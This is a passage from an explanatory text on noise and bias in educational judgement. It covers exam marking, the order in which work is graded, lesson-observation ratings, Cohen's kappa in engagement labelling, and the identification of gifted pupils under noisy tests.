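These are still the latest official figures by subject. Sherwood complains in *Exam marking consistency* that Ofqual has published them only once, in November 2018. Ofqual's yearly statistics on challenges to grades are a poor substitute. In 2024 schools and candidates challenged 331,330 grades, and the boards changed 74,665 of them, 99.6 percent upwards. This doesn't show that examiners are too severe, because candidates whose grades are too high by luck have no reason to challenge them, and so the changes would be mostly upwards even if the original errors were evenly balanced. Sherwood (2026) points out in *How many exam grades include marking errors?* that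 the share of all grades with a marking error remains unpublished.

The boards can correct shared leniency more easily than noise. They set grade boundaries after the marking, so if every examiner of a paper is two marks generous, raising the boundaries by two marks restores the grades. Moving the boundaries cannot correct for one unusually harsh examiner, because the same boundaries apply to every candidate.

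### Irrelevant information and vague criteria

Bias that affects only some pupils is harder to find, because the average mark can look sound. Experimenters find it by giving markers identical work with different information about the pupil who wrote it. John Malouff and Einar Thorsteinsson combined 20 such experiments, with 1,935 markers, in *Bias in Grading* (2016). Irrelevant information, such as the pupil's ethnicity, physical attractiveness or earlier performance, moved marks by an average of 0.36 standard deviations.

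When all the markers in an experiment judge the same piece of work, the standard deviation of their marks is the noise. A bias of 0.36 standard deviations therefore adds 0.13 (0.36²) to the mean squared error, while noise adds 1. For a single mark, noise is a much larger problem than bias. But a pupil from a disfavoured group may meet the same bias from one teacher after another, while the noise in different teachers' marks tends to cancel out over a school career.

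David Quinn's experiment, published in 2020, links this kind of bias to the wording of the grading scale. He asked 1,549 American teachers to assess a short piece of writing by a second-grader, aged seven or eight. The two versions differed only in the name of the child's brother, Dashawn or Connor, which was meant to suggest that the author was Black or White. On a scale that asked how the writing compared with grade level, teachers were 4.7 percentage points more likely to place the supposedly White child's writing at grade level or above. Quinn found no gap on the other scale, which set out specific things to look for in the child's account of an event.

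The phrase "at grade level" is vague, so a teacher deciding whether a piece of writing meets that standard has to compare it with their own idea of what children of that age write. If teachers' ideas differ at random, the result is noise. If many teachers expect less of Black children, the result is social bias, in this case with a measurable average error.

Messer and colleagues' rubric illustrates noise. Its definition of an F for correctness was fairly concrete, and graders agreed most at the bottom of the scale, on projects that did not run or contained no student code. The definition of a D mentioned that "some tasks are incomplete", while a C allowed minor details to be wrong. The rubric did not define "some" or "minor", and graders differed most on the middle grades. Part of that pattern would appear under any rubric, because a project at the bottom of a scale can only be graded too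 high.

There is less evidence that clearer criteria reduce bias than that vague criteria allow it. Quinn used a single piece of writing, and his specific scale was clearer than the vague one but also measured a narrower quality. Teachers may have different expectations of Black and White children's writing in general without applying them when judging whether a story recounts an event.

A clear criterion can also be biased, as it would be if raters judged engagement by whether pupils' eyes were on the screen. Making a criterion clearer can also make it less valid. *Modernizing Ground Truth* observes that ratings that need more interpretation are harder to agree on but often more closely associated with what pupils later learn. A rubric that left graders nothing to interpret would probably make the students' programming projects much less inventive.

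### The order of the pile

The order in which a marker grades students' work should not affect the grades. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) tested whether it does. The study used University of Michigan records from Canvas, the online system in which students submit work and staff mark it. After excluding very small and very large classes, pass/fail tasks and similar cases, it had about 10 million grades given by human markers between 2014 and 2022.

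In one study, work marked 51st to 60th in a marker's queue scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than work marked in the first ten, after allowing for students' previous grades and other characteristics. The markers' comments also became more negative and less polite later in the queue.

When marks fall as marking goes on, the early marks may be too generous or the later ones too harsh. Pei and colleagues argue that marking quality declines, because students whose work was marked later questioned their grades more often, even after allowing for the grade itself. This is weak evidence, since the increase was only about a third of a percentage point. Whichever marks are wrong, students marked later are at a disadvantage when they compete with those marked earlier.

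If the order is random, this effect is occasion noise. A student's essay gets a lower mark because it came fifty-fifth that evening, and the student's next one may come third. But Canvas sorts work by surname unless the marker chooses otherwise, and over 40 percent of the queues in the study followed that order closely. In those queues, students whose surnames began with A were marked 8th on average, and those whose surnames began with Z were marked 40th.

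In a class of 60, marks might fall steadily by 0.2 standard deviations from the first script marked to the last. If the marker shuffles the pile every time, the typical effect on a student's mark is about 0.06 for one assignment and about 0.01 for the average of forty. If the marker works in alphabetical order, the last student loses 0.1 relative to the class average on all forty. Both arrangements produce the same average mark and the same total error on any one assignment, so the university would see no difference between them. However, alphabetical marking turns noise that would mostly average out into a bias against students with names late in the alphabet.

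Pei and colleagues checked this by looking at markers who work from Z to A. In their classes, students late in the alphabet got higher marks than those early in it. This is the best evidence in the study that order is the cause. In a pile with no particular order, marks could fall because markers choose to leave weak work until last, but that choice has nothing to do with students' surnames.

The text of the 2023 paper gives the surname penalty for students from U to Z as 0.15 standard deviations, but its chart, which is more believable, shows effects no larger than about 0.02 in either direction. The paper also reports how often each surname group fell in each part of the queue, and if marks decline steadily, those shares imply a gap of about 0.04 between A–E and U–Z. KQED gives the difference as 0.6 points out of 100, which is equivalent if marks have a standard deviation of 15 points.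 The penalty is small for any one piece of work, but it is easy to remove. Shuffling the queue would turn the bias back into noise, because the marker's tiredness would still affect marks but would no longer consistently disadvantage the same students.

### Rating lessons

School systems also rate teachers, usually by sending somebody to watch a lesson and score it against a list of qualities. The Measures of Effective Teaching project, a large American study from around 2010, recorded thousands of lessons on video so that several trained people could score the same one. For one widely used instrument, the Framework for Teaching, the project's 2012 report by Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger divided the variance in a single score roughly like this:

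| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between teachers | 37% |
| Differences between one teacher's classes | 4% |
| Differences between lessons | 10% |
| Raters' general severity | 6% |
| Everything else, including raters' responses to particular lessons | 43% |

The rows for classes and lessons reflect differences in the teaching, not noise in judgement. A teacher may teach better on Thursday than on Tuesday, and raters who notice this are rating correctly. The difference leads to error only when a school judges the teacher's whole year by Tuesday's lesson. Level noise is small here, and most of the problem is in the last row, as it was for the sentencing judges.

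Andrew Ho and Thomas Kane (2013) then had the people who would do the rating in practice score videos of 67 teachers. The raters were 129 principals, other administrators and teachers in one Florida district. Adding a second observer improved reliability more than having the same observer watch another lesson, probably because an observer's stable pattern noise carries over from one lesson to the next.

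Ho and Kane also found a small bias in administrators, who scored teachers from their own school about a tenth of a point higher than outsiders did on a four-point scale. But both groups ranked those teachers in much the same order, so the bias would matter mainly where a fixed score decides who gets tenure or a bonus.

Even careful selection and training leave a great deal of noise. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) analysed ratings of mathematics lessons from about fifty American schools. The 63 raters had backgrounds in mathematics, had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to keep their standards aligned. Yet the generalizability of a single rating, the share of its variance that reflects lasting differences between teachers, was only about 0.11. As in the table above, differences between lessons and between parts of one lesson lower this figure, as does the raters' noise.

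Hardy then compared the raters with small computer models trained on the human ratings and with general-purpose GPT models given written instructions. Both kinds of model scored transcripts of the same lessons. By the usual measure, the trained models did better than people. For instance, on the quality of the teacher's explanations, two humans' ratings correlated at 0.27, while a trained model's ratings and a human's correlated at 0.46.

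A model can agree with a human rater more closely than another human does without any special insight into teaching. If two humans' ratings correlate at 0.27, a noise-free score made up only of what the humans share would correlate with either of them at the square root of 0.27, or 0.52. A model that learns from many raters comes close to that shared part because their individual quirks cancel out in training. But the shared part includes any bias the raters have in common, and anything else that affects all their ratings but has little to do with the teacher.

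Although the trained models agreed well with human raters, their generalizability on the explanation item was 0.00, compared with 0.15 for the humans. They had learned to predict how people would rate a stretch of a lesson, but their predictions did not distinguish one teacher from another. Hardy also found spurious correlations, and racial biases in both the human and the model ratings, that the standard measures of agreement had not revealed. Adding the GPT models' scores to human ones would have made the ratings worse. For some qualities of teaching, though, Hardy estimated that the trained models could cut the cost of human rating by 80 percent and also reduce bias.

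## Agreement between labellers and the labelling of engagement

Hardy's trained models looked good because their ratings agreed with people's ratings. Researchers who study pupils' engagement also judge labels by agreement. They ask two or more people to label the same clips or watch the same children, and treat the labels as sound if they mostly match.

### Cohen's kappa

The plain percentage of matching labels is too generous, because two labellers will match on some clips by luck. The usual correction is *Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

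$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of clips on which the labellers agree. $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used every label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels to clips at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at chance level.

Suppose two labellers watch 100 clips and agree on 92 of them. Their kappa depends on how many pupils they call engaged.

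| | Each calls 95 clips engaged | Each calls 50 clips engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "engaged" | 91 | 46 |
| Both say "disengaged" | 1 | 46 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Observed agreement, $p_o$ | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Agreement by luck, $p_e$ | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| **Kappa** | **0.16** | **0.84** |

In the first set, chance alone would make both labellers say "engaged" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of the clips and "disengaged" on another 0.25 percent, a total of 90.5 percent. Their actual agreement of 92 percent is only 1.5 points higher, so kappa is 0.015/0.095 = 0.16. In the second set they also agree on 92 percent of the clips, but chance would produce only 50 percent agreement, so kappa is 0.42/0.50 = 0.84.

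The low figure reflects a real weakness in the first set of labels. Each labeller marked five pupils as disengaged, but only one pupil is on both lists. A school that used one list to decide whom to help would help mostly different children from a school that used the other.

The two pairs of labellers are equally noisy, however. If "engaged" is scored as 1 and "disengaged" as 0, half the average squared difference between two labellers estimates noise squared, which is 0.04 in both sets. The variance that the labellers share is 0.0075 in the first set and 0.21 in the second. Kappa is the shared variance divided by the total variance, which gives 0.0075/0.0475 = 0.16 and 0.21/0.25 = 0.84. For yes-or-no labels, kappa is therefore essentially the coefficient that generalizability theory uses for judging cases against a fixed standard. The same holds for graded scales if researchers use *weighted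 kappa* with quadratic weights, which count a two-step disagreement four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

Kappa therefore reflects how much the labellers' judgements scatter relative to how much they think the pupils differ. Like the generalizability coefficient, it cannot detect an error that all the labellers share, and such an error can even raise kappa.

### What a labeller can see

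*The Faces of Engagement* (Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues, 2014) takes three of the several sides of engagement from an earlier review of 44 studies. Behavioural engagement is taking part, for example by staying on task and following the teacher's directions. Emotional engagement is a pupil's attitude to the work, such as interest or boredom. Cognitive engagement is the quality of the thinking, including attention, memory and creativity. The three don't always go together. For example, a pupil who does every exercise correctly but hates it has high behavioural engagement and low emotional engagement.

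A labeller can see only a pupil's behaviour, and the same behaviour can have several meanings. A pupil who pauses for ten seconds may be thinking hard or may have drifted off. People often scowl when they concentrate and smile when they are frustrated, and a yawn may come from boredom or a late night. Deciding whether a pupil is confused therefore requires far more inference than counting the words the pupil speaks, which requires almost none.

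To deal with this, some researchers train observers to use everything they can see and hear in the classroom, while others ask labellers to judge only how engaged a person looks.

### Observers in the classroom

The Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol, or BROMP, takes the first approach. It began in 2004 as a way to study pupils using educational software, and Ocumpaugh, Baker and Rodrigo set out the current version in the *BROMP 2.0 Technical and Training Manual* (2015). An observer watches one pupil at a time, in an order fixed beforehand. According to the University of Pennsylvania's page on the protocol, observers would otherwise tend to look at whatever was most interesting. Lively pupils would then be over-represented.

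The observer has up to 20 seconds to judge each pupil and records behaviour and emotional state separately. The behaviour codes are on task, on-task conversation, off task, and "gaming the system", which means exploiting the software to advance without learning. The codes for emotional state are usually boredom, confusion, engaged concentration and frustration. If the pupil changes during the 20 seconds, the observer records what came first. If nothing fits, or the observer can't tell, the observer records a question mark.

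Observers judge a pupil by posture, face, words, screen and dealings with other people, all taken together. In the experience of Ocumpaugh and colleagues, observers agree much less when told to focus on specific cues. No single cue settles whether a child is confused, so observers who rely on one cue each are likely to reach different answers. Markers, by contrast, disagreed most when the criteria were vague, but they can check specific criteria such as whether a program runs.

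To qualify, a novice watches the same pupils at the same time as a certified trainer, and they use a hand signal or countdown to start each observation. After at least 60 observations, they compute kappa separately for behaviour and emotional state, and the novice needs 0.6 or more on both. A novice who fails discusses the disagreements with the trainer, usually gets more practice and tries again. After three failed rounds, the trainer decides whether to continue.

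Ocumpaugh and colleagues acknowledge that any such threshold is arbitrary. Published recommendations run from 0.4 to 0.8, and the same kappa is harder to reach with some sets of pupils than with others. They defend a fairly low threshold partly by arguing that a lot of imperfect data can be more reliable than a little excellent data. This holds when the imperfection is noise, but not when it is bias that observers have picked up from their trainers.

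A test of sixty observations is also small enough for a novice to pass by luck. Suppose chance alone would produce 40 percent agreement, and the novice's agreement with the trainer would have a kappa of 0.5 over thousands of observations. To score 0.6, the pair must agree on at least 46 of the 60 pupils. The novice has about a 16 percent chance of doing so in one test, and about a 40 percent chance of doing so at least once in three tests without getting any better. Having to pass on both scales makes a lucky pass less likely.

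The test leaves out any observation that either person marked with a question mark. That is reasonable, since a question mark isn't a judgement of the pupil's state, but it excludes the pupils who are hardest to read, so kappa measures agreement on the clearer cases.

Journal reviewers sometimes ask researchers to retest observers' agreement at every school. Ocumpaugh and colleagues reply that this is often impractical and that too much practice could do harm. They cite an argument that drilling observers until they agree on ambiguous behaviour pushes them all towards one category. In terms of the error equation, drilling would replace noise with bias, and kappa would rise.

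Culture can bias observers too. When researchers adapted the protocol for India, local colleagues told them that pupils there consider it inappropriate to show frustration, so Indian observers look for contempt instead. Ocumpaugh and colleagues recommend observers from a similar background to the pupils, and they let only natives of a country set its initial standard of agreement. Two foreigners who both misread politeness as contentment would agree with each other.

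### Labelling video

Whitehill and colleagues took the second approach. They filmed 34 American undergraduates playing demanding memory and reasoning games on an iPad, then asked students from several disciplines to watch the videos with the sound off and rate them from 1 ("not engaged at all") to 4 ("very engaged"). They told the labellers to judge how engaged the person appeared and not to guess what was going on in the person's mind. So a labeller who saw a still image of someone mid-blink was supposed to give it a 1.

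The team first tried continuous labelling, in which labellers pressed arrow keys to raise or lower a rating as the video played. This worked badly because labellers got used to each student's recent behaviour and began to rate the student relative to it. They also didn't know how to rate a brief glance to the side, and they couldn't keep their ratings in time with the video. Sümer, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) later used continuous labelling for 15 pupils in real secondary-school lessons.

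Whitehill's team then had labellers give one rating to a whole clip or a single frame. Weighted kappa was 0.39 for 60-second clips, 0.68 for 10-second clips and 0.56 for single frames. Labellers said the long clips were difficult because a student might look bored at the start and absorbed at the end. But the rating procedure also differed. Two people rated the 60-second clips, watching every session from beginning to end, while seven rated the 10-second clips in random order. The two who watched in order may have got used to each student, as the continuous labellers did.

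Many later datasets use clips of about ten seconds. The most widely used is probably DAiSEE, and researchers still train models on it, as in *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (2025). For *DAiSEE*, Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues (2016) recorded 112 students watching an educational and a recreational video. Ten crowd workers rated every clip from "very low" to "very high" on engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration. The team left out a neutral option because early labellers had tended to choose it when unsure. Unsure labellers therefore had to guess, whereas BROMP observers can record a question mark.

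The crowd's ratings were poor. Two teams of three psychologists agreed on labels for 1,157 of the clips, and Gupta and colleagues discarded the ratings of every worker whose weighted kappa with the psychologists was below 0.5. The typical clip kept four of its ten ratings. The team dropped clips with fewer than four ratings left, which cut the collection from 12,583 clips to 9,068. They combined the remaining ratings with a method that gives more weight to workers who seem more accurate.

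The final labels matched the psychologists' on 70 percent of the clips that both had labelled. That figure overstates the agreement, because the team had kept only the workers who agreed with the psychologists on those clips. Much of the agreement is also due to chance, because 94 percent of the clips are labelled high or very high for engagement (61 very low, 459 low, 4,477 high and 4,071 very high). If the 70 percent applies to engagement, and the psychologists used the four levels in similar proportions, chance alone would give 45 percent agreement and kappa would be about 0.46.

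DAiSEE has so few disengaged students that it resembles the first of the two worked examples. Someone who called every clip engaged would be right 94.3 percent of the time, and Gupta and colleagues' best model reached 94.6 percent.

Newer datasets often report higher agreement. *OPEN* (2025) describes recordings of older adults in online rehabilitation classes, where labellers started a new segment whenever a person's behaviour or emotional state changed. In *Gaze to Insight* (2026), two researchers recorded only whether postgraduates in group work were looking at another student, a laptop or something else, and did not label engagement.

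| Source | What people labelled | Unit | Options | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitehill and colleagues | Apparent engagement | 60 seconds | 4 | 0.39 |
| Whitehill and colleagues | Apparent engagement | 10 seconds | 4 | 0.68 |
| Whitehill and colleagues | Apparent engagement | One frame | 4 | 0.56 |
| *OPEN* | Behaviour | Until it changes | 3 | 0.83 |
| *OPEN* | Emotional state | Until it changes | 5 | 0.71 |
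| *OPEN* | Engagement | Until it changes | 3 | 0.81 |
| *Gaze to Insight* | Direction of gaze | One frame | 3 | 0.78 |

These figures can't be used to rank the datasets by quality, because the first three are weighted and the others are not, and the mix of people in each dataset affects all of the figures. In *OPEN*, one of the three options for engagement is "not visible". Labellers can easily agree that somebody has left the picture, which probably raises kappa without making them any better at recognising engagement. Within *OPEN*, though, the same labellers watched the same people, and they agreed less about emotions than about behaviour. Ocumpaugh and colleagues usually find the same among BROMP observers.

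Some teams also discard images or videos that labellers disagree on. Whitehill and colleagues threw out 28 percent of their first set of images because two labellers' ratings were more than one step apart. *Context-Aware Academic Emotion Dataset and Benchmark* (2025) introduces *RAER*, a dataset of students' emotions for which about ten people labelled each video and only videos with consistent labels were kept. The remaining data are less noisy, but they are also easier to judge than an ordinary classroom, which includes pupils who are hard to read.

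According to *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025), three experts independently rated each of the 11,300 clips in *EngageNet* on a four-level scale. Expertise may make the ratings steadier, but the experts still see only outward behaviour. *Attention-Guided Dual-Stream Learning for Group Engagement Recognition* (2026) acknowledges this limit in a dataset of real classrooms, where the labels of low, medium and high group engagement mostly reflect observable behaviour.

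### What pupils report about themselves

Pupils know things about their own state that no observer can see. *Detection of Emotions during Learning with AutoTutor* (Graesser, McDaniel and colleagues, 2006) compared students' judgements of their own emotions with those of observers. Twenty-eight undergraduates spent 32 minutes learning about computers from AutoTutor, a program that teaches through typed conversation. Immediately afterwards, each watched a video of their own face and screen. The video stopped every 20 seconds, and the student chose the state they had been in: boredom, confusion, flow (absorbed interest), frustration, delight, surprise or neutral. They could also stop the video themselves to mark a feeling in between.

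A week later, each student judged another student's video in the same way. Two research assistants trained in reading facial expressions judged all the videos. The table shows the kappas for every pair of judges.

| Who is compared | Every 20 seconds | At moments people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Learner and another student | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Learner and each trained judge | 0.11 and 0.13 | 0.31 and 0.24 |
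| Another student and each trained judge | 0.11 and 0.15 | 0.36 and 0.37 |
| The two trained judges | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The trained judges agreed with each other far more than either agreed with the learner, and noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The judges' kappa with each other at the 20-second stops was 0.31. If kappas behaved like correlations, and what the two judges had in common were exactly the learner's real state, each judge would match a perfect self-report at about the square root of 0.31, or 0.56. The actual figures are around 0.12, and the learners' self-reports would have to be about 95 percent noise to lower the agreement that far. It is more likely that the judges and the learners were partly judging different things, with the judges labelling how a feeling looked and the learners reporting the feeling itself.

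Agreement was much better at the moments people chose, but those were the obvious ones. Confusion, delight and frustration were the most common states there, while neutral was the most common at the fixed stops. The chosen moments also gave only 78 to 180 judgements per pair, against about 2,500 at the fixed stops. The 0.71 shows that trained people recognise strong expressions, but it is little evidence of how well they agree during the long quiet stretches of a lesson.

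If observers regularly read a bored pupil's still face as concentration, two of them would both write "engaged concentration" and their kappa would be high. They would still be biased if the label is supposed to cover how pupils feel and the pupils are right about themselves. Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues (2024) consider this case in *Says Who*, which compares observers' labels with students' own reports as the standard for training software.

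Self-reports are not the true value either. Some pupils think it is cool to say they are bored, others find it embarrassing, and pupils differ in what they think "engaged" means. Asking pupils during the lesson interrupts their learning, and asking them afterwards relies on their memory. Young children don't yet sort emotions into the categories that adults use. Graesser and colleagues left open whether the learner or the expert should be the standard, and suggested that the answer might depend on the emotion.

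Another weakness of self-reports is that nobody can run a noise audit on them, because only one person has access to how a given pupil feels. In the *DREAMS* dataset, 32 people rated their own engagement every 40 seconds while watching videos. If one of them gives mostly 4s and another mostly 2s, the first may be more engaged or may just give higher ratings for the same level of engagement, and we can't tell which from the data.

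### Raised hands and quiet pupils

Labellers can also agree because they share a poor definition. *Modernizing Ground Truth* gives the example of a project that counts pupils as engaged if they raise their hands. Anybody can see a raised hand, so labellers will agree almost perfectly, but they will miss every engaged pupil who stays quiet.

Suppose 60 of 100 pupils are engaged, of whom 30 raise their hands and 30 work silently. Two labellers following a rule that counts raised hands as engagement each call 30 pupils engaged, and they agree on 98 of the 100. Chance alone would give 58 percent agreement, so kappa is 0.40/0.42, or about 0.95. Yet about 30 of each labeller's 100 labels are wrong, including those for all the silent workers.

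Now suppose the project treats quietness as the sign of engagement. Kappa may again be high, but the labels miss pupils arguing with a neighbour about how to solve the problem. Whitehill and colleagues point out that questionnaire items such as "sitting quietly" seem to measure compliance with rules more than engagement. BROMP reduces this risk by having a separate code for on-task conversation.

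If half the labellers judged engagement by raised hands and the other half by quietness, kappa would be very low, and the researchers would know that their definition was a problem. A team whose labellers all used the same bad rule would get a kappa high enough for most journals, even though the labels were wrong.

Labellers can also reach agreement through discussion. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, describe a project outside education in which two experts relabelled disputed cases independently, then discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus. Kappa was 0.49 before the discussions and 0.85 after. The discussions may well have corrected real mistakes, but the second figure measures how well the experts settled their differences and doesn't measure how far two people would agree if they worked alone. If the more confident expert usually won the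 argument, the final labels have that expert's bias.

### Agreement on the event but not the second

Labellers sometimes see the same things but still get low agreement scores. In continuous video they may agree that something happened but mark its start and end at different times, which researchers call the *linking problem*.

Suppose two people watch ten minutes of video and mark every second in which a pupil is off task. They both find the same five episodes, each eight seconds long, but one of them reacts four seconds later than the other. They agree on 560 of the 600 seconds, or 93 percent. Because the pupil is rarely off task, they would agree on 88 percent by chance, so kappa is only 0.46. They would fail BROMP's test even though they found the same episodes. *Modernizing Ground Truth* cites a study of activities in classroom videos in which raw agreement often exceeded 90 percent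 while kappa was low.

The paper also prints eleven lines from a tutoring session in which two coders marked where the student had made an error. Each coder marked four lines, but only two were the same, the ones where the software displayed its "incorrect" message. If each line counts as one case, kappa is 0.21. Three of the four disagreements are about where to mark an error. For instance, one coder marked the student's wrong answer and the other marked the tutor's "Not quite" five seconds later. The fourth is a real difference of opinion over whether a slip that the student corrected immediately counts as an error.

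Whether a four-second lag is noise depends on what the labels are for. It doesn't matter for measuring how often pupils go off task, but it matters a great deal for finding out what the teacher said just before they did. BROMP's countdown and Whitehill's fixed clips both prevent the problem, though a fixed clip may contain two different states.

### Which kind of error it is

Kappa combines all these disagreements in one figure. In the second worked example, the labellers agreed on 92 pupils and disagreed on eight, four in each direction. If all eight disagreements had gone the same way, so that one labeller called 54 pupils engaged and the other 46, kappa would still be 0.84. Eight disagreements in one direction suggest that one labeller is stricter, which is level noise, while an even split suggests pattern noise. Researchers can tell these apart by counting how often each labeller uses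 each label in the data they already have.

*Managing Subjectivity in Data Annotation* (King, Burleigh and Smith, 2026) gives examples of both noise and bias. When the authors' organisation, the Learning Agency, asked experts to rate answers to careers questions, many were harsh at first because they compared each answer with the one they would have written. This causes level noise if only some experts do it, and bias if they all do. People who rate mathematics videos may also disagree about what "engaging" means, which causes pattern noise because one likes a fast presenter and another a clear diagram.

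Getting used to a pupil can cause noise or bias. If labellers watch clips in random order, a rating will depend partly on which clip happened to come before, which is occasion noise. If they all watch a session from start to finish, they will probably get used to the same pupil at the same point and make the same mistake, which is bias. Labellers' standards may also drift over weeks of work. One labeller drifting alone adds to level noise, but a team that drifts together after a meeting becomes biased.

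| Source of error | Kind of error | Does it lower kappa? |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller is stricter about every pupil | Level noise | Yes |
| Labellers look for different signs of engagement | Stable pattern noise | Yes |
| A labeller's verdict depends on mood or on the previous clip | Occasion noise | Yes |
| Labellers mark the same event seconds apart | Noise only if the exact time matters | Yes |
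| Every labeller looks for raised hands, or for quietness | Bias | No |
| Every observer mistakes hidden boredom for concentration | Bias, if the label covers feelings | No |
| Every labeller gets used to the same pupil in the same order | Bias | No |

None of the kappas above comes from people judging the same clips twice, so they can't separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise.

To detect the errors in the last three rows, researchers need evidence from outside the labelling. Whitehill and colleagues compared their labels with students' scores on a test taken after playing the games, and found a correlation of 0.47. Scores on a test taken before the games predicted the later scores about as well, with a correlation of 0.44. The correlation with the labels is better evidence for them than any kappa, because a definition of engagement unrelated to learning would be unlikely to produce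 it. But it doesn't prove that the labels captured engagement. *Modernizing Ground Truth* points out that labellers who mistook frustration for confusion could still predict poor results, because the two states often occur together.

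## Identifying gifted pupils from noisy ratings and scores

The label "gifted" can determine whether a child gets a place in a special class, harder work or permission to skip a grade. A mistake can therefore do more harm than one wrong engagement label, which usually covers only a few seconds of video. In the United States, a teacher or parent usually nominates a child, the school tests the nominees, and those who score above a cut-off get the label. *The Impact of the Nomination Stage on Gifted Program Identification* (McBee, Peters and Miller, 2016) cites a 2012–13 survey in which 33 states said when their schools usually identified pupils. The most common answers were after a teacher's referral (20 states) and after a parent's (19).

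### Schools that mean different things by "gifted"

According to the National Association for Gifted Children, American school districts typically write their own identification policies, so cut-offs and definitions vary. Before Texas adopted a state plan, some schools there selected the top 5 percent of pupils each year and others the top 15 to 25 percent, according to TEMPO's *Looking Toward the Future*. In the seven districts that Long, Peters and colleagues (2024) studied in *The Limits of Multiple Measures to Increase Equity in Gifted Programs*, the share of pupils labelled gifted ranged from 5 to 20 percent.

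Experts don't agree on a definition of giftedness either. In *Rasch Analysis of a Rating Scale for Gifted and Talented Identification*, Nelson (2014) describes a shift from equating giftedness with a high IQ to developing whatever talents a child shows. In a national survey from 2005, *Assumptions Underlying the Identification of Gifted and Talented Students*, Brown, Renzulli and colleagues found that teachers and administrators opposed relying on IQ or achievement scores alone. In *How Does Your Identification System Measure Up?*, Stambaugh, Lee and colleagues (2024) say that the field has had essentially no common criteria for judging an identification system.

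A child can therefore be labelled gifted in one school and not in the next without anyone having made a mistake. The difference is noise only if the two schools are supposed to apply the same standard. *A Simple Procedure for Combining Ability Test Scores* (2026) describes a Wisconsin lawsuit by a parent whose child had received gifted services in one school and been refused them in another. The state's rules required only that districts use "multiple criteria", and the judge said the rules should be consistent across schools.

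Researchers have to define a true value before they can count errors. McBee and colleagues call a pupil gifted if the pupil's *true score* on the district's own test, the average the pupil would get if tested many times, is above the cut-off. The error rates below depend on that definition, and someone who thinks giftedness is mainly creativity would count different children as missed.

### What a cut-off does to noise

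Suppose a district tests every pupil twice, a few weeks apart, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8. The district labels the top 5 percent as gifted, which is 50 pupils in every 1,000. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 25 of the 50 pupils chosen on the first test would also be chosen on the second, and about 25 others would replace the rest.

The table repeats the calculation for better and worse tests, assuming that results differ between the two testings only because of noise. McBee and colleagues published the middle column, and the last column is calculated from the same model.

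| Correlation between two testings | Share of the true top 5% who pass one test | Share of those who pass once who would pass again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 82% | 74% |
| 0.90 | 74% | 64% |
| 0.80 | 63% | 49% |
| 0.70 | 54% | 39% |

The last column is lower because both test results contain noise, just as two ordinary examiners agree with each other less often than with the definitive mark. A single test also misses a larger share of the top pupils when a school sets a higher cut-off, because more of the qualifying pupils are then close to the line, where a few points decide whether they qualify. With a correlation of 0.95, which McBee and colleagues regard as about the best a real test can do, a single test finds 84 percent of the true top tenth but only 76 percent of the true top hundredth.

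*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to the average the next time. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the cut-off for the top 5 percent is 124.7, and the pupils above it average 130.9. Some of them are there because they had a good day, which they may not have again. If the correlation between the first and second scores is 0.8, the group's second average should be 80 percent as far from 100, or 124.8. That is almost exactly the cut-off, so about half the group falls below it the second time.

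None of these children has become less able. For the pupils who make the list on the *second* testing, the average on the first was also 124.8, so they seem to have improved. A head teacher who retests only the children already in the gifted programme will see a decline and may blame the programme for it.

David Lohman and Katrina Korb found in *Gifted Today but Not Tomorrow?* (2006) that most children who score in the top few percent on ability and achievement tests in one grade do not stay there for more than a year or two. They attributed this partly to noise, but also to children learning at different rates and to the content of the tests changing from grade to grade.

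Researchers have argued over how much of the loss is real. NWEA, an American testing organisation, co-wrote a study of whether top pupils stay at the top. Critics objected that it had not separated pupils who fell back because of school or home from those who had merely regressed to the mean, and NWEA replied in *What Does Regression to the Mean Mean?* The same problem arises over longer periods. PsyPost reports a 2025 analysis of British twins in which only 16 percent of the children with high cognitive scores at age 7 still had them at 16, while 8 percent of average scorers had moved up. The 16 percent reflects both real change over nine years and noise, since tests of young children are fairly noisy. Retesting after a few weeks would mostly isolate the noise.

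### How many pupils a nomination stage loses

McBee and colleagues modelled a school that tests only nominated children to find the top tenth of its pupils, using a test with an excellent reliability of 0.95. For nominations, they used published figures for a commercial checklist on which teachers rate each pupil's general intellectual ability. The checklist's correlation with the test ranged from 0.48 for the Cognitive Abilities Test (CogAT) to 0.73 for the Test of Cognitive Skills.

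| Confirming test | Correlation with teachers' ratings | Qualified pupils found if the top half by rating take the test | Qualified pupils found if only the top tenth take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogAT | 0.48 | 71% | 28% |
| Wechsler intelligence scale | 0.67 | 80% | 40% |
| Test of Cognitive Skills | 0.73 | 82% | 45% |
| Any of them, given to every pupil | – | 84% | 84% |

With CogAT and the strict nomination rule, a school of 1,000 pupils would label 31 children instead of the 100 it wanted. Of those 31, 28 would really qualify. Another 72 children who qualify would not get the label.

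If a teacher nominates a child who doesn't qualify, the test will probably catch the error, but it can't correct for a teacher overlooking a child who does, because that child never sits the test. Compared with testing every pupil, a nomination stage therefore always misses some qualified children and never finds additional ones.

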